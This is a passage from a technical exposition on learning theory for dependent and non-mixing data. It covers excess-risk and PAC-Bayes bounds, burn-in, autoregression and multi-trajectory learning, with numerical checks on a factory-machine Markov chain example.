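For any fixed function in place of f̂, the right side is a martingale, and mixing does not affect its size. The left side needs only a one-sided comparison with its expectation. A function's mean squared difference from f* along the log must be at least an eighth of its mean squared difference under the stationary distribution. For this, the log only has to visit the relevant states often enough, whereas a bound on the generalisation gap requires it to visit them in the right proportions to within 1/√n.

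Ziemann and Tu ensure the one-sided comparison with a condition on the fourth moments of the functions g = f − f*. On average over the trajectory, E[g⁴] must be at most C(E[g²])^a for some a above 1. This prevents a function from hiding its difference from f* in a few rare states. On a finite chain it holds with a = 2 and C equal to one over the smallest state probability. For a = 2 and functions bounded by B, the theorem reads

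E[excess risk] ≤ 8M + s² + B² · N(s) · exp(−n/(8CΓ²)),

where M measures how well the set of functions can fit the noise, N(s) is the number of functions needed to cover the set at resolution s, and Γ is the norm of a matrix of φ-type dependence coefficients. Dependence appears only in the exponential. It can even fade more slowly than exponentially, as long as Γ² grows more slowly than n by a sufficient margin.

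For the factory chain with inputs 0 and 1, 8M is at most 32σ²/n, while the actual excess risk is about σ²/n. Here C = 2 and Γ² ≈ 380, so for coefficient errors up to 1 the exponential term is 2 · exp(−n/6,075), which falls below 1/n only when n reaches about 72,000. The real burn-in is a few hundred steps at most, so the theorem gives the correct rate but no useful bound for a log of 10,000 steps.

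The assumption that the true function belongs to the set is hard to check. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, drop it when the set of functions is convex. For a set with d parameters, the leading term of their bound is of order

V(d + ln(1/δ))/n,

where V is the largest variance, over functions g in the relevant part of the set, of the sum of W_t g(x_t) divided by √n, with g scaled to mean square 1. This variance includes the correlations over time. In the example where the label is always 1, V = 19 and the theorem reproduces the loss found above. With independent noise, V = σ² and the loss disappears. They call the rate near mixing-free because the bound has no mixing factor beyond the dependence that the variance already contains.

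Their proof uses blocks, which usually reduce the effective sample size to the number of blocks, but it differs from the usual argument in the inequality it applies to the block sums. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of a sum of k losses, which is k times the range of one loss, so it reduces the effective sample size by a factor of k even when the data are independent. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the sum, which is only k times the variance of one loss when the losses are uncorrelated.

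For the label-repeating predictor, if blocks of 75 steps are independent and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding limit at n = 1,000,000 is 0.0106 and the Bernstein limit is 0.0011. At n = 10,000 the limits are 0.106 and 0.037. They are proportionally closer because Bernstein's inequality also has a term proportional to k/n, which still dominates at this n.

This residual term causes the burn-in. For linear regression with bounded independent noise, the required n grows with the square of the block length. If the unspecified constant in the condition were 1, the factory would need about 24,000 steps for a single coefficient.

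Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, point out further limits of these theorems. The theorems cover only squared loss, their conditions can be hard to verify, and the burn-in for smooth non-linear functions may grow exponentially with the dimension of the process.

### When slower mixing helps

In a linear system, slow mixing can make the parameters easier to learn. Consider the autoregression X_{t+1} = aX_t + ξ_{t+1} with independent normal noise of variance 1. The least-squares error is

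â − a = Σ X_tξ_{t+1} / Σ X_t².

The numerator of the error is a martingale with variance n·E[X²], and the denominator is close to n·E[X²], so the error has variance of about 1/(n·E[X²]) = (1 − a²)/n. When a is close to 1, the noise accumulates into large values of X_t, which make the coefficient easier to estimate.

*Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) proved finite-sample guarantees for this behaviour. When 1 − |a| exceeds a constant multiple of ln(1/δ)/n, the error is of order √((1 − |a|)ln(1/δ)/n). At a = 1 the process does not mix, and the error shrinks faster, like 1/n. The paper's theorem for multidimensional systems also covers matrices whose largest eigenvalue has absolute value 1. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) later defined a method as learning without mixing if the constant in its error rate is much smaller than the mixing time.

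The number 1 − a² is also the pseudo-spectral gap of this process. It multiplies the variance of the estimated parameter, but it is in the denominator of Karagulyan and Alquier's bound on the generalisation gap. The table shows both effects for n = 10,000. The last column is for a classifier that errs whenever the value is negative, so its risk is 1/2 and its training risk is the share of negative values in the log.

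| Coefficient a | Standard error of â | Excess risk of one-step forecast | Standard deviation of the classifier's training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.0044 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 | 0.059 |

The excess risk of the forecast does not change with a, because the error in the coefficient shrinks by the same factor as the inputs grow.

The three columns measure different quantities on the same trajectory, so these theorems do not contradict the bounds with a reduced sample size. A PAC-Bayes bound on the gap must hold for every posterior, including one concentrated on the classifier in the last column, whose training risk fluctuates more as a grows. The regression theorems compare one estimator's risk with the best achievable risk. Fluctuations that affect both predictors alike cancel in this comparison, and the noise condition makes the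 remainder a martingale. If the noise may depend on the input, the cancellation is incomplete, and the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues applies.

These theorems also do not determine how large the risk is, because an excess risk of 0.0001 is possible whether the best predictor is nearly perfect or nearly useless.

### Fast rates in PAC-Bayes theory

PAC-Bayes methods also bound the excess risk. For dependent series, the remainder in such a bound cannot in general be improved beyond order 1/√n, but *Fast rates in learning with dependent observations* (Alquier and Wintenberger, 2012) proves that it is of order 1/n under squared loss and φ-mixing. Alquier and colleagues extended this rate to some other losses. Both results bound the excess risk of one constructed predictor, and both require φ-mixing.

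Alquier and Kengne (2025), in *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds*, replace φ-mixing with a positive pseudo-spectral gap, which admits more Markov chains. Their key assumption is Bernstein's condition,

E[(ℓ(θ, Z) − ℓ(θ*, Z))²] ≤ K · (R(θ) − R(θ*)),

where θ* is the best predictor. A predictor with nearly optimal risk must therefore have nearly the same loss as θ* on most observations. Squared loss satisfies the condition when labels and predictions are bounded, and so does the logistic loss for bounded predictions.

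The proof applies Paulin's Bernstein inequality, which Karagulyan and Alquier also use, to the difference between the two losses. Write E(θ) for the excess risk R(θ) − R(θ*). The condition bounds the variance by K·E(θ), so for nγ_ps ≥ 1 the logarithm of the exponential moment is at most

4λ²K·E(θ)/(nγ_ps − 10λ).

Alquier and Kengne choose λ = nγ_ps/(32K + 10). The denominator is then 32Kλ, and the whole expression equals λE(θ)/8. After division by λ, the term for randomness and dependence is an eighth of the excess risk, so one can move it to the left side of the inequality. The remaining term, (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ, is of order 1/(nγ_ps).

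Dependence still reduces the effective sample size from n to nγ_ps in this result. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs come from two sources, and the active source switches with probability p, as in the factory machine example. The gap γ_ps is again 4p(1 − p), so 10,000 observations with p = 0.05 count as 1,900. The labels are a function of the input plus independent noise. If that function is smooth, the example also satisfies the conditions of the theorem of Ziemann and colleagues, whose leading term contains the noise variance and no factor of 1/γ_ps. The reduction in this example therefore comes from the method of proof.

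Their theorem covers the logistic loss and Gibbs posteriors over neural networks. If γ_ps stays above a fixed positive number, these posteriors reach the best possible rate for independent data, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants are large for a log of moderate length. With squared loss, labels and predictions between 0 and 1, and 20 candidates that include the true regression function, K = 4 and λ is about 14. The calculation above then bounds the excess risk of the candidate with the lowest training risk by 0.50. For independent data, it gives 0.09.

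The excess risk in this theorem vanishes only if nγ_ps goes to infinity, which for small p means that np must also go to infinity. This is the same boundary as in the fault-free log, where guarantees broke down once p fell below about 2.3/n. Choosing λ also requires a lower bound on γ_ps, which Alquier and Kengne suggest estimating on finite chains. For the factory chain, their condition for an estimate within 50% of the true value requires about 38,000 steps, times an unspecified constant.

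### Ergodic systems in 2026

In the July 2026 preprint *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*, Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco drop the assumption that the trajectory starts in its stationary distribution. They predict the next state of a system by regularised non-linear least squares and measure the risk under the stationary distribution. They also treat systems that depend on several past states, and systems with finitely many states, which include simple models of next-word prediction.

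Their main tool is a way of writing a dependent sum as a martingale, and the factory chain shows how it works. Let h(x) be the silent classifier's loss in state x minus its risk, so h = ±1/2. One looks for a function g that satisfies the Poisson equation,

g(x) − E[g(X_{t+1}) | X_t = x] = h(x).

Here the expected value of h after one step is 0.9h, so g = 10h. The sum h(X_1) + ... + h(X_n) then equals a martingale plus the boundary term g(X_1) − g(X_{n+1}), which is at most 10 in absolute value.

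The range of the martingale's steps is ten times that of the losses. Each step has size 0.5 with probability 0.95 and size 9.5, in the opposite direction, with probability 0.05. Its variance is 19/4, which equals the variance factor calculated earlier from the correlations. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to these steps gives a PAC-Bayes bound of about 0.17 on the gap for the 20 classifiers. For a general p, the factor of 10 becomes 1/(2p), so the range grows without limit as switching slows.

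Kachaiev and colleagues need uniform geometric ergodicity to control g. For a Markov chain this is equivalent to a finite mixing time, so the Gaussian autoregression does not satisfy it. The three-state machine satisfies it no matter how rarely it wears out, but a log without the worn-out state is not enough to determine its mixing time.

### More than one trajectory

Shekhtman and colleagues observe that many processes are interesting because they do not mix, and give human dialogue, walking gaits and wearable-sensor data as examples. They instead use many independent trajectories, without counting each as a single observation. For maximum-likelihood estimation in a parametric model that contains the true process, they obtain error rates that scale with all mT observations from m trajectories of length T, under conditions that do not require mixing. Some of these results are impossible with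 a single trajectory. For certain unstable linear systems, the least-squares estimate from one trajectory does not converge to the true parameters, however long the trajectory is.

The argument based on the fault-free log also fails when there are several independent logs. Suppose the factory has logs from m machines, each starting in the stationary distribution. If a machine is faulty a share R of the time, the probability that no log contains a fault is at most (1 − R)^m, however slowly the machines switch. With 95% confidence, five fault-free logs rule out R = 1/2, and 100 limit the silent classifier's risk to 0.03. This bound requires the stationary start. If every log begins when somebody switches on a new machine, 100 fault-free logs are evidence only that new machines rarely fail early.
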